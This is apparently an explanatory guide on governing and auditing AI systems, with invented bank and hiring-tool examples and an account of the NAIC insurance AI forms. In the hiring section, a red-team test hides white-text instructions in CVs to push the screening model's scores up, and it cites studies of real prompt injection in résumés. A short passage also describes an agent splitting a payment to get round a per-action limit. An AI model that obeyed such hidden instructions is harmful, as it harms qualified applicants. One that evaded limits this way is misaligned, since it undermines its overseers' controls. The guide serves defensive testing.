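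IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore, recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in health care, and for irreversible ones, such as making a payment or sending a message. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.

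For the bank's assistant, the record might look like this:

| Action | What the assistant may do | Who granted permission | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the applicant's account | Act alone | Officer handling the application | When the bank decides the application or the officer hands it over |
| Enter an income that matches salary deposits | Act alone | Head of consumer lending | At the next release, or on 1 December 2028 |
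| Enter any other income | Act after an officer approves the figure | Head of consumer lending | At the next release, or on 1 December 2028 |
| Email an applicant | Write a draft for an officer to send | Head of consumer lending | At the next release, or on 1 December 2028 |
| Change a customer's bank details | Nothing | Nobody may grant this | Does not apply |

Under IMDA's rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an officer who isn't allowed to see the accounts of the bank's own employees shouldn't be able to have the assistant read them for her. The framework also recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording whether it acts independently or on behalf of a particular person. Otherwise, the log might show that an officer entered an income when the assistant entered it through her login.

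The expiry dates are an addition to keep old permissions from building up. Suppose an officer lets the assistant read a customer's account in June and moves to the mortgage team in July. If her permission never expires, the assistant could still read that account in September on behalf of someone who no longer works on the case. Tying the permission to the customer's application avoids this, and nobody has to remember to cancel it. The software has to enforce the expiry because an agent might not follow a date written in its instructions.

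Limits on single actions can also fail. An agent that may pay up to €500 without approval could pay a €1,400 bill in three parts. It might do so simply because the larger payment kept failing. A daily limit on the total per customer would prevent this.

Agents that delegate work to other agents are harder to control. IMDA warns that current authentication systems, which check who is making a request, are typically designed for a single person. They work poorly when one agent starts several others, or when an agent acts for several people with different permissions. Until those systems improve, a cautious deployer could forbid its agents from passing a permission to another agent unless a named person has approved it for that agent.

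Requiring approval for everything would bring back the 40-second review. If the assistant sent an officer 300 requests a day, she would spend three hours and 20 minutes on them even at that speed. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee all of an agent's work at scale. It recommends short, clear requests, training in how agents commonly fail, automated alerts for unusual behaviour, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. The bank could use seeded requests for those audits. For example, the assistant could send an officer an income figure that the payslip doesn't support, and the software would block the entry even if she approved it.

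## A complete set of records for one hiring system

A failed test should lead to a change in the intended-use statement, which in turn changes what the software must block and how many applications people have to read. The example below shows these changes in a complete set of records. The company, tool and results are invented.

A logistics company in the EU receives 20,000 applications a year for warehouse and customer-service jobs. It buys a tool that a vendor has built on another company's language model. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 against the job's written requirements and ranks them by score. Recruiters read applications that score 60 or more and rarely read the others.

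The vendor first sold the tool in January 2028, so the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply. As a private employer, the company doesn't have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it writes a short impact assessment anyway.

### Three tests and their consequences

Before launch, the company tests version 5.1 on three slices of 300 past applications each. An error is a qualified applicant ranked below the cut, so the company must first decide who is qualified. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that outsiders rarely have a large collection of CVs whose correct ranking is known. The company only needs to know whether each applicant is qualified. Two recruiters separately compare each CV with the job's requirements, without seeing the tool's score, and the testers use only the applicants whom both accept. This leaves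 out borderline cases, where the tool may do worse.

The company sets its pass limit in advance, requiring the 95% upper bound on the error rate to be no higher than 3%. With 300 cases, that allows up to three errors.

| Slice | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap of more than a year | 3 | 1% | 2.6% | Pass |
| Foreign qualifications | 6 | 2% | 3.9% | Fail |
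| Scanned CVs | 18 | 6% | 8.8% | Fail |

Asking the model about career gaps could not have replaced the test. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tended to agree that people with employment gaps perform as well as anyone else, but a model can give that answer and still give low scores to CVs with gaps.

Foreign qualifications do not pass, even though the measured error rate of 2% is below 3%, because six errors in 300 cases are also compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The tool may still be accurate enough, since one with a true error rate of exactly 2% would fail this test about 85% of the time. The company doesn't have enough evidence yet, so recruiters read these applications themselves, about 1,200 a year, until the tool makes at most 20 errors in a test of 1,000 new cases.

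The tool still scores these applicants, but the company's software hides the scores from recruiters, so their judgements can supply the new test cases. If half of the applicants are qualified, collecting 1,000 cases will take 20 months and about 333 hours of reading.

The result for scanned CVs is much clearer. When the testers type out the 18 CVs that failed, 16 score above the cut, but only one does when they run the same scans again, so the tool evidently has trouble reading scans.

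Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found a similar weakness. They presented the same fictional candidates' qualifications in different ways and checked whether a model still preferred the same person in each pair. In one small model, simulated layout and text-extraction errors changed the result in 47% of these comparisons, and padding the CV with extra words changed it in 25%. Some pairs were equally qualified, so not every change was a mistake. Larger models may do better.

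Scanned CVs make up 2% of applications, or 400 a year. Recruiters can read them all in about 67 hours, at ten minutes each, so the company excludes scans from the system's intended use instead of waiting for the vendor to fix the problem. Its upload page sends any file without machine-readable text straight to a recruiter.

### Hidden text in CVs

The red team adds white text on a white background to the CVs of unqualified applicants. When the text is an instruction to rate the applicant as an excellent match, the score rises above the cutoff in 14 of 20 attempts.

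Real applicants do this too. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs and found hidden text designed to influence software in about 1% of them. At that rate, the company would receive about 200 such CVs a year. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills, so a filter that looked for instructions would miss most of them.

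The company turns each page of a CV into a picture, has software read the text from it, and compares the result with the text in the file. If the file contains text that isn't visible on the page, a recruiter reads the CV and decides whether the applicant was cheating or had used a badly made template. The company could give the tool only the text read from the picture, which would keep hidden text out, but that would make every CV a scanned CV, and the tool has just failed on those.

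In the retest, the original attack fails 20 times out of 20. In ten more hours of testing, however, the testers get some unqualified applicants above the cut with visible self-praise, which the filter can't catch. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-promotional text without any new qualifications reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage disappeared when many did. Applicants for warehouse jobs are often similar, so the company is fairly exposed to this tactic.

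Ana Ruiz, the head of recruitment, accepts this remaining risk for version 5.1 until 1 August 2028 because a recruiter reads every CV above the cut before inviting anyone to an interview.

The company also adds a monthly count of CVs with hidden text to its monitoring plan. It expects about 17 and sets an alarm at 30, which would go off by chance about once in 30 years. A count below five also triggers an alarm, because it probably means the filter has stopped working. These figures assume the 1% rate that Zhang and colleagues found elsewhere, so the company will replace them once it has measured its own rate.

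### The set after four months

The company launches the tool on 1 February 2028. These extracts show its records on 31 May.

| Record | Extract |
|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Version 5.1 ranks applicants for warehouse and customer-service jobs, with a cut at 60. Excluded: scanned CVs, management jobs, promotions. Recruiters decide on foreign qualifications without seeing the score. |
| Impact assessment | Qualified people may lose a job because the tool ranks them too low. The risk is highest for scanned CVs and uncertain for foreign qualifications (tests of 20 January). Changing only the names in 1,000 pairs of CVs revealed no clear racial gap. |
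| Test results | Version 5.1, cut at 60, 20 January: 3, 6 and 18 errors in 300 cases each. A list of the failed CVs is attached. |
| Red-team report | Version 5.1: hidden text worked in 14 of 20 attempts, and in none of 20 after the fix. Visible self-praise still works. A. Ruiz accepts that risk until 1 August. |
| Decision rights | A recruiter may overrule any score. The HR duty manager may suspend the tool. The compliance director approves new versions and restarts. |
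| Monitoring plan | Monthly: count CVs with hidden text; read 50 random applications from below the cut. Weekly: rescore 100 stored CVs. If six or more cross the cut, the HR systems analyst responds within an hour. |
| Log | Application 3417, 6 April, 14.02: version 5.1, score 54, below the cut. A recruiter read it in the monthly sample and invited the applicant, because the tool had missed a forklift licence. |
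| Incident record | 14 March: 11 scanned CVs reached the tool, because phone scanning apps had added machine-readable text. Recruiters read all 11 and invited two people. The upload page now also checks for pages that are mostly image. |

A reader can trace a claim through these records. The statement excludes scanned CVs because of the test on 20 January. The incident record shows that the exclusion failed in March and how the company fixed it. The logs show which version scored the 11 applicants.

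### The vendor changes the model

On 5 June, in the fifth month of use, the vendor announces that version 6.0 will replace version 5.1 on 20 June. The new version uses a newer language model because the old model's maker is retiring it.

Such retirements are routine. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, but an employer that buys a hiring tool from a vendor isn't Anthropic's customer. If the vendor has 60 days and uses 45 for its own tests, the employer gets 15. The toolkit in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* prompts builders of hiring tools to identify events in other companies' systems, such as model updates, that could cause errors. Before signing, an employer could usefully ask its vendor what those events are and how much notice it will get.

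The invented bank's default was to keep the old version if nobody approved the new one in time. The logistics company can't do that, because version 5.1 will no longer exist. Its default therefore has to be to stop the tool and have recruiters read every application. That would take about 64 hours a week, including the applications they already read.

The vendor has to decide whether the new model is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. The company should ask for that decision in writing. Even if the vendor declared the change in advance, the company's existing tests cover a version it no longer uses. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviour has got worse.

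Schnurr cites EU product guidance under which a modified product doesn't need new tests for aspects the modification hasn't affected. The guidance is for providers, but the company can sensibly apply the same principle to its own records.

| Record | State on 20 June | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Out of date | Issue a new one once the tests are complete |
| Impact assessment | Partly out of date, because the name test used version 5.1 | Repeat that test and revise the risks |
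| Test results | Out of date for current use, but still evidence about past decisions | Rerun all 900 CVs |
| Red-team report | Valid for the hidden-text filter, which is the company's own software; out of date for visible self-praise | Repeat the self-praise attacks |
| Accepted risk | Lapsed, because it covered only version 5.1 | Ask the head of recruitment to decide again |
| Monitoring plan | Out of date for anything based on scores | Measure new normal rates |
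| Decision rights | Valid | Tell recruiters about the new version's typical mistakes |
| Logs and incident records | Valid as history | Keep them, and log version 6.0 from its first case |

The company can rerun the tests quickly because it kept the CVs and the recruiters' judgements. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of this kind and running it automatically whenever the model or the prompts change. The judgements that recruiters have made on foreign qualifications since February are also still useful, because the new version can score the same CVs. If the company had kept only the old scores, it would have to start collecting those cases again.

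The testers run each CV five times. Only the first run counts towards the pass limit, as in January. The other four help separate real changes from chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.

They also repeat the name test. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictional candidates who differed only in their names. A 2023 OpenAI model favoured distinctively White names by 2.1 percentage points. A 2024 model from the same company favoured distinctively Black names by 0.6 points, and a 2026 model showed no clear gap. The old model's result may therefore not show even which group the new model favours. If the two candidates in a pair get different results as often as they did with the 2023 model, testing 1,000 pairs gives the company about an 80%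 chance of detecting a 2.1-point gap, but would probably miss a 0.6-point gap.

The name test again finds no clear gap. The three slices give these results:

| Slice | Errors, version 5.1 | Errors, version 6.0 | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap of more than a year | 3 | 9 | 5.2% |
| Foreign qualifications | 6 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Scanned CVs | 18 | 3 | 2.6% |
| All 900 cases | 27 | 17 | Not used |

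Version 6.0 is more accurate on these tests overall, with the total down by more than a third. But recruiters already read the scanned CVs and foreign qualifications, so the improvements there help nobody yet. Results for people with career gaps have worsened. If 1,500 qualified people with career gaps apply each year, the number the tool ranks too low rises from about 15 to about 45.

Real updates can have the same effect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted on every task which answers would get worse, so the company can't safely retest only the cases that look doubtful.

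Another customer's results may not help much either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. After one small update to Google's Gemini, only 2.3% of judgements got worse, but with a different prompt, the share that got worse was much higher for nearly all the model families.

The compliance director has to decide whether the company keeps using the tool. The company can't keep CVs with career gaps out of the tool, as it did with scans, because its software can't recognise a gap before the tool has read the CV. Asking about gaps on the application form might put people off applying. She therefore refuses to approve version 6.0 with a cut-off of 60, and recruiters read every CV from 20 June.

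The testers then try a cut of 50, which the vendor's instructions allow. They use 300 new CVs with career gaps, because the company chose this cut after seeing the old results. They find two errors, so the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.1%, which passes. With the lower cut, recruiters read about 1,800 more applications a year, which takes 300 hours.

The new cutoff may also let in more unqualified people who praise themselves, so the red team repeats those attacks at that cutoff. Ruiz accepts the risk again, this time for version 6.0. The compliance director signs a new intended-use statement and restarts the tool on 10 July. She continues to exclude scanned CVs because three errors is only just within the pass limit and reading the scans manually takes little time.

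### Checking the records against each other

Every record in this set looks reasonable by itself. Comparing them would reveal several faults.

All records except those kept as history should show the same version number. A search for "5.1" after the restart finds it in that week's logs because the company's software writes the number as fixed text. The software should instead copy the number from the vendor's response to each request. Until it does, a rejected applicant could get an explanation based on the wrong tests.

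Every excluded use needs a control to prevent it. The upload page was supposed to divert scanned CVs, but the company discovered in March that some were getting through. It could have found this problem before launch by uploading scans made in different ways, including with phone apps.

Every accepted risk needs a measure that would show whether it is getting worse. Ruiz accepted the risk from visible self-praise, but the monitoring plan counts hidden text, which the filter already catches. Recruiters already read every CV above the cut, so they could tick a box when an applicant doesn't meet the written requirements. A rising count would give Ruiz a reason to reconsider accepting the risk.

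The alarm for every threshold should go to someone with the authority to act. When six stored CVs cross the cutoff, the alarm goes to the HR systems analyst, but only the duty manager may suspend the tool. If the alarm goes off on a Friday evening and the duty manager doesn't answer, the tool could score about 140 more people before Monday morning. The company should let the analyst suspend it.

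## How a set of records is assessed

The cross-checks in the hiring example compare the logistics company's records with each other, so they can't find a mistake that appears in all of them. If the testers had miscounted the errors in January and everyone had copied their figure, the records would still have matched. To find that kind of mistake, an assessor (who may be an internal or outside auditor, a customer or a regulator) has to check the evidence the records are based on.

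### Four questions about a record

An assessor can ask four questions about any record, and the same record can do well on one and badly on the next.

| Question | How the assessor answers it | What a "yes" leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record there? | Ticks it off a checklist | That it contains anything useful |
| Is it specific and current? | Reads it and compares versions and dates | That it is true |
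| Does its evidence support its claim? | Recalculates the results and repeats tests | That staff use the system in the way the testers assumed |
| Does practice match it? | Interviews staff and samples logs | That the practice is good enough |

Suppose the logistics company had let version 6.0 of its ranking tool go live on 20 June and taken no action in response. The next day it would still have had all eight kinds of record, so an assessor using a checklist would have passed it, although a few minutes' reading would have shown her that the test results covered version 5.1 rather than 6.0.

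Some technical-looking checks are only checklist items. For example, one afternoon of poor testing could pass the red-teaming check by Buscemi and colleagues. Their check for tamper-evident logs can be more thorough, because an assessor can alter an entry in a copy of the log and see whether the software detects the change.

An assessor can find vague or outdated records by reading them, but an invented test result can be as precise as a real one. To find out whether the evidence supports a claim, she has to redo some of the work. For example, the company claims that version 6.0, with a cut of 50, ranks fewer than 3% of qualified applicants with career gaps too low. The assessor can quickly recalculate the upper bound from the two errors in 300 cases, and she can put some of the stored CVs through the tool again and compare the scores. Neither check would reveal that the company's recruiters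 had misjudged who was qualified, so she should also give a sample of the CVs to an experienced outside recruiter who hasn't seen the scores or the original judgements.

She should also ask for a list of every test the company ran. The company's test allows three errors in 300 cases, so a tool with a true error rate of 3% has only about a 2% chance of passing. If the company quietly repeated the test ten times with new cases, the tool would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once.

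To check practice, the assessor looks at records from ordinary weeks rather than test results. The head of recruitment accepted the risk from applicants who praise themselves because a recruiter reads every CV above the cut before inviting anyone. If the assessor draws 59 invitations at random and the logs show that a recruiter opened the CV first in every case, the share of exceptions is probably below 5%. Ten invitations would be too few, because if recruiters skipped one CV in ten, there would still be a 35% chance of finding no exceptions. The company should not choose the sample, since it could leave out the exceptions.

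The assessor can check whether recruiters read the CVs they open by comparing the time between log entries with the time it takes to read a CV carefully. She can also ask recruiters, without their manager present, what they do when they are busy. She can watch them work too, though most people are more careful when someone is watching.

Staff can follow a record faithfully and still do harm if the record is bad, for example by applying a pass limit that was always too lax. By contrast, a company of 12 people may watch its one AI system closely and write almost nothing down, so it would fail the checklist but do well in the interviews. An assessor with only two days should therefore pick the few claims that would hurt people most if they were false and trace each one from the document to the daily work, rather than read the records in order and run out of time.

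### The US insurance regulators' forms

State regulators supervise insurers in the United States and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2026 some of them tried out a common set of forms for examining how insurers use AI. They first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, then renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. It gives regulators a common way to gather evidence during an examination or a separate inquiry. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new law.

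The forms come in four parts, called exhibits. In version 5.0, which dates from the end of August 2026, they work like this:

- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts the AI systems it uses in each part of its business, from marketing to claims. It separately counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material financial impact.
- In Exhibit B, it describes its programme for governing AI, either as a narrative or through a checklist.
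- In Exhibit C, it gives details of each high-risk model that the regulator asks about.
- In Exhibit D, it shows which of 24 listed types of data its models use, from aerial imagery to voice analysis, how they use them, and whether the data come from inside the company or from a vendor.

A regulator may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. The checklist in Exhibit B covers 16 topics, such as how the insurer evaluates whether a system still suits its intended use. For each topic, the insurer must now name the relevant document and the page, which makes it much easier for a regulator to find and read the passage. The draft from early 2026 had a column for the page number only.

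In the narrative version, NAIC has regulators ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The last question is useful because an insurer that halved its claims team may have trouble showing that people still review claims carefully.

Exhibit C has 15 fields. The right-hand column below is an inference about what an assessor could request next.

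| Fields | What the insurer enters | What an assessor could request next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 12 | Model name and version; launch date; date of the last test | Logs showing whether the tested version is the one in use |
| 2, 3, 10 | Uses and purpose; type of model; whether it automates, augments or supports decisions | Figures on how often staff depart from the output |
| 5, 6 | Who developed it; whether the insurer bought it or had it made; whether the insurer can modify it | The contract and the vendor's update notices |
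| 7, 8, 9 | Risk class; possible harm to consumers; limitations | The criteria for the risk class, and results for the groups most at risk |
| 11 | How the insurer tests outputs, validated the model before launch and monitors it now | Test records, alarm thresholds and what staff did after an alarm |
| 13, 14 | Effects on financial statements, risk assessment or controls; how the insurer reviews legal compliance | The latest review |
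| 15 | Actions against the insurer over the model, as far as the law allows it to disclose them | Complaints and incident records |

Most of these fields show whether the insurer has specific, current information about its model, but not whether that information is true. In field 11, an insurer could simply state its policy, such as validating every model before launch and monitoring drift quarterly. The form doesn't require it to attach a test record or an example of an alarm that led to a change. Field 12 can reveal a problem on its own, for example if the last test took place in 2024 and the vendor has since released a new version.

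The form also focuses on the model, though the prompts, connected tools and permissions around it can matter as much. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, made this point to the regulators in August 2026. He described UK AI Security Institute tests of multi-step cyberattacks, in which giving models ten times as much computing budget improved their performance by 59% without any retraining. An insurer could enter the same model name and version number in Exhibit C for both the smaller and larger budgets. It could mention its guardrails under limitations, but the form has no field for what a model is allowed to do or who can switch it off.

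Under the instructions for Exhibit C, regulators should use the answers to plan what to examine next, and an examination can include files and interviews. Judging the exhibit as if it were a whole audit would therefore be unfair. How useful the forms are depends on how often regulators carry out that further examination.

### Who decides what is high-risk

The insurer sets the criteria for which models are high-risk. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the draft from early that year, states that Exhibit C relies on the company's own assessments of risk and materiality, and version 5.0 does the same. An insurer that rates its claims model as moderate-risk may therefore never have to provide the details that would show whether the rating was right.

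There are decent reasons for this. Insurers know their models better than regulators do, and a fixed list of high-risk uses would miss new ones. Regulators may also ask how the insurer assesses risk. Since version 5.0, they have explicitly asked for an inventory of models that lists each one's "inherent" risk, meaning its risk before any controls.

A model's risk is rated without counting controls such as staff review. Suppose an insurer has a model that recommends refusing claims, and the insurer believes its staff catch most of the mistakes. If the insurer could rate the model low because of that review, the model would be left out of Exhibit C, and no regulator would ask whether staff really catch the mistakes.

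Some models could still be missed because of how the forms define a direct impact on consumers. Under Exhibit A, a model has a direct impact if it automates decisions about consumers or "augments" those decisions by suggesting an answer. A tool that only provides information counts as "support". Software that summarises a claim file for an adjuster would probably count as support, yet an adjuster who reads only the summary may refuse a valid claim if the software leaves out a crucial medical report. Imsirovic listed claim summaries among the uses that call for meaningful review by someone with enough information, time and authority to question the result.

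The definition of an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is also narrow, covering only decisions that harm a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. An insurer might read it as excluding lawful harm, or harm that nobody has yet shown to be unlawful.

A regulator can check an insurer's ratings without taking over the rating itself by picking some of the lower-rated models at random and requesting Exhibit C for those as well. If an insurer has 100 such models and has rated ten of them too low, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. Sampling won't find tools that are missing from the inventory. To find those, the regulator could compare the inventory with the insurer's software bills, or ask adjusters which programs they had open that morning.

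### What the pilot has shown

According to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), the pilot began in March 2026 with 12 states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. It was to run through September, though the NAIC cautioned that some states might not finish by then. NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of minutes and slides, records that the states met almost weekly. Some used the forms in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions.

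The best public evidence of what the regulators learned is the list of changes in version 5.0. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which summarizes those changes, shows that much of the trouble was unclear wording. The regulators had to clarify the difference between an AI system and an AI model, define materiality, and spell out requests that earlier versions had only implied, including the one for an inventory. If an insurer and its regulator count different things as "a model", the totals in Exhibit A are useless. The regulators also added questions on explainability and on how insurers oversee vendors' models.

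The summary doesn't say how many high-risk models the insurers reported, or whether any state checked an answer against a log and found it false. A Florida regulator called the pilot process effective, citing the collaboration between states. The states wanted to learn whether the forms help insurers explain their governance and help regulators understand it, which they could do without finding any bad models.

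To learn whether examiners can identify bad models from the forms, the states would need cases where they already knew the answer, like the seeded cases used to test loan officers. They could take a few models with confirmed faults, give only the completed forms to examiners who don't know about the faults, and count how many of the faults they find.

Insurers objected mainly to the scope of the forms. *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), written on behalf of the American Council of Life Insurers, asks regulators to begin with Exhibit A alone, request Exhibit C only in limited cases and drop Exhibit D as too burdensome. The council's 275 members hold 93% of the industry's assets. Version 5.0 keeps Exhibit D, but the insurers have a point about it, since an insurer that licenses a model built on another company's language model may have no way to find out what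 data went into it.

Their marked-up draft also excluded algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. That would have been a serious mistake. It would have left a score that an underwriter follows in 99% of cases out of the count, because she makes the final decision. The regulators kept models that advise people. They also kept generalized linear models, a statistical method insurers have long used to set prices, although several commenters wanted to exclude them. Version 5.0 lists these models in a separate column, so a regulator can quickly see if an insurer uses nothing else.

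The trade group also asked the states to run the pilot consistently. The states remained free to adapt the questions to different kinds of examination, but this makes results hard to compare. If Iowa finds more problems than Vermont, the reason could be differences in the insurers, the questions or the examiners.

The working group planned two more versions after 5.0 and aimed to consider the last one for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting. NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) scheduled it for an hour at noon on 16 November. Individual states can go further. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported on the same day that California's insurance department was asking insurers about their use of AI.

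### Evidence that practice matches policy

Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. His talk was for discussion and didn't change how AM Best rates insurers, but it contained some of the most practical advice in the NAIC's papers. He named four areas where a company should be able to show more than a policy. The table gives an example of weak and strong evidence for each area, and most of the examples are invented.

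| Area | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of model names | A list showing which decisions each system affects and how much it can do alone |
| Validation and monitoring | A dashboard that has never led to a change | A drift alarm in May, after which the insurer limited the model's use |
| Human oversight | "There is a human in the loop" | A claim that an adjuster paid after the model had recommended refusal, with her reasons |
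| Vendors and agents | A contract clause on updates | A test showing that staff could return to the previous version within an hour |

When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, the answer he hears most consistently is that there is a human in the loop. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked him whether insurers were starting to put this in writing. Imsirovic said that most of it still came up in conversation and that he hadn't seen much documentation. This is an impression, because AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, but he talks to many insurers and has little reason to embarrass them.

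A single example of an adjuster overruling the model is weak evidence that adjusters check its output. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year can surely find one, and it will show the assessor its best. The assessor should ask for the three most recent overrides, or choose a date and ask for every override made that day. If the insurer can't produce any, either the model is very good or the adjusters aren't checking its output.

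### Assurance cases

The four questions apply to one record at a time, while an assurance case combines records into an argument. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have used this method to argue that dangerous equipment is safe, in what is called a safety case.

A small one for the logistics company might look like this:

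- Claim: while the company uses version 6.0 with a cut of 50, qualified people with career gaps nearly always reach a recruiter.
- Argument: this holds if the tool rarely ranks them too low, if the company would notice a change for the worse, and if someone could then stop the tool.
- Evidence that errors are rare: two errors in 300 new cases, with an upper bound of about 2.1%.
- Evidence that the company would notice a change: each month, recruiters read 50 random applications from below the cut, and each week, software rescores 100 stored CVs.
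- Evidence that someone could stop the tool: a timed drill in which the HR systems analyst switched it off on a Friday evening.

Each of these records may look fine on its own, but read together as an argument, they don't show that the company would notice a rise in the error rate for qualified people with career gaps. If that rate rose to 10%, the errors would affect about 12 people a month. If 800 applications a month fall below the cut, there is roughly a 45% chance that the monthly sample of 50 would include none of these 12. The weekly rescoring might also miss the change. If 15 of the 100 stored CVs have career gaps, six of those 15 would have to cross the cut to set off the alarm, unless other CVs crossed it too. The company would do better to draw a separate monthly sample of people with career gaps, whom recruiters can identify by reading the CVs.

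The danger of an assurance case is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The writer first states that the tool is acceptable and then searches the files for support. The writer includes the result of two errors in 300 but may, without any dishonesty, leave out the earlier result of nine errors at a cut of 60 because it concerned a different setting. That earlier result would show a reader how much the number of errors depends on the setting.

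One remedy is to give a different person the same files and the same amount of time to argue the opposite claim, that the tool shuts out qualified people with career gaps. She might point out that the company has no figures on borderline candidates, because its tests left them out. The final document should contain her best points, including any the company couldn't answer, and the company's answers to the rest.

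### When the assessor can't see everything

An assessor can judge only the evidence she is given, and the people who wrote the records often choose that evidence. Suppose a bank claims that its AI assistant is unlikely to send one customer's details to another. In its summary for outsiders, the bank supports this claim by describing software that checks every draft email for other customers' data. An assessor with full access also sees examples the bank left out of the summary, in which the software missed another customer's balance.

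She may still agree that the risk is low, but mainly because the assistant can only write drafts, which a loan officer reads before sending. Someone who has only the summary could reach the same conclusion for a worse reason.

The reason the risk is low matters if the bank later lets the assistant send emails by itself. The risk may stay low if the reason is that the software works well, but somebody has to assess it again if the reason is that an officer reads every draft.

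The assessor may not get every record she asks for. For example, the bank may not let her see the restricted annex to its red-team report, and the vendor may refuse to hand over its logs. Her report should list what she asked for and didn't get, and mark the claims that depended on it as "not assessed". If she calls them "supported" because nothing she saw contradicted them, the bank benefits from withholding the evidence.

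### Who does the assessing

The table compares four kinds of assessor. Its entries are judgements about what is typical, and some internal auditors are stricter than the table indicates, while some regulators are more lenient.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Widest: staff, files and live systems, all year round | Weakest, since the auditors work for the deployer | High if they have technical skills |
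| Paid outside audit | Whatever the contract allows | Better, but the deployer chooses and pays the firm | Anything from reading policies to repeating tests |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures and a selection of records | Similar to a paid audit | Covers the organisation broadly and any one system thinly |
| Regulator's inspection | Backed by legal powers | Strongest | High in a full examination, low in a questionnaire |

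ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. A certificate shows that an outside body found those procedures in order within a stated scope, but it isn't a test of any system's accuracy. A bank could hold one while its credit-scoring system wrongly rejected a third of recent immigrants, provided the bank had a reasonable procedure for finding such problems and hadn't found this one yet. A customer who receives a certificate should first check that its scope includes the system the customer cares about.

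The usefulness of a paid audit depends heavily on who wrote the instructions. If the bank asks the firm only to check whether the documentation is complete, the firm can do that well without ever examining the score. The bank can make the result more credible by letting the firm choose the sample, paying the same fee whatever it finds, and publishing the instructions with the findings. It shouldn't hire the firm that designed its tests, because that firm would be assessing its own work. Some laws, such as New York City's on hiring tools, require a bias audit by an independent auditor, but an employer that pays for the audit still has some influence over it.

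Regulators don't depend on the deployer for future contracts, but they have many companies to supervise and few people who can test an AI system, so the insurance pilot included training for the states' staff. Its instructions also allow a regulator to accept answers that the insurer has already given to another state, if they are still current. This saves time, but if one state fails to notice a false answer, other states could accept it too.

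A customer usually sees the least, perhaps a summary and a certificate, but it can still decline to sign the contract. For a deployer choosing a vendor, that option may be more useful than the access an auditor gets a year later.

A deployer can combine these assessors fairly cheaply. Internal auditors could examine every high-risk system each year, and an outside firm could repeat their work on a few systems that it picks at random. If the firm examines three of 20 systems and finds that the internal auditors missed serious faults in two, the board has reason to suspect that the auditors also missed serious faults in some of the other 17.

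### Whether two assessors would agree

If two competent assessors would reach different conclusions about the same file, the result depends partly on who assesses it. An organisation can measure this disagreement by giving both assessors the same file and comparing their conclusions before they discuss it.

Suppose two assessors each check whether the evidence supports 40 claims in the logistics company's records. Both accept 26 claims and both reject four. The first assessor alone accepts six, and the second alone accepts four. They agree on 30 of the 40 claims, or 75%.

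But two people who accept most claims will often agree by luck. One accepted 80% of the claims and the other 75%, so even if each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of them. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

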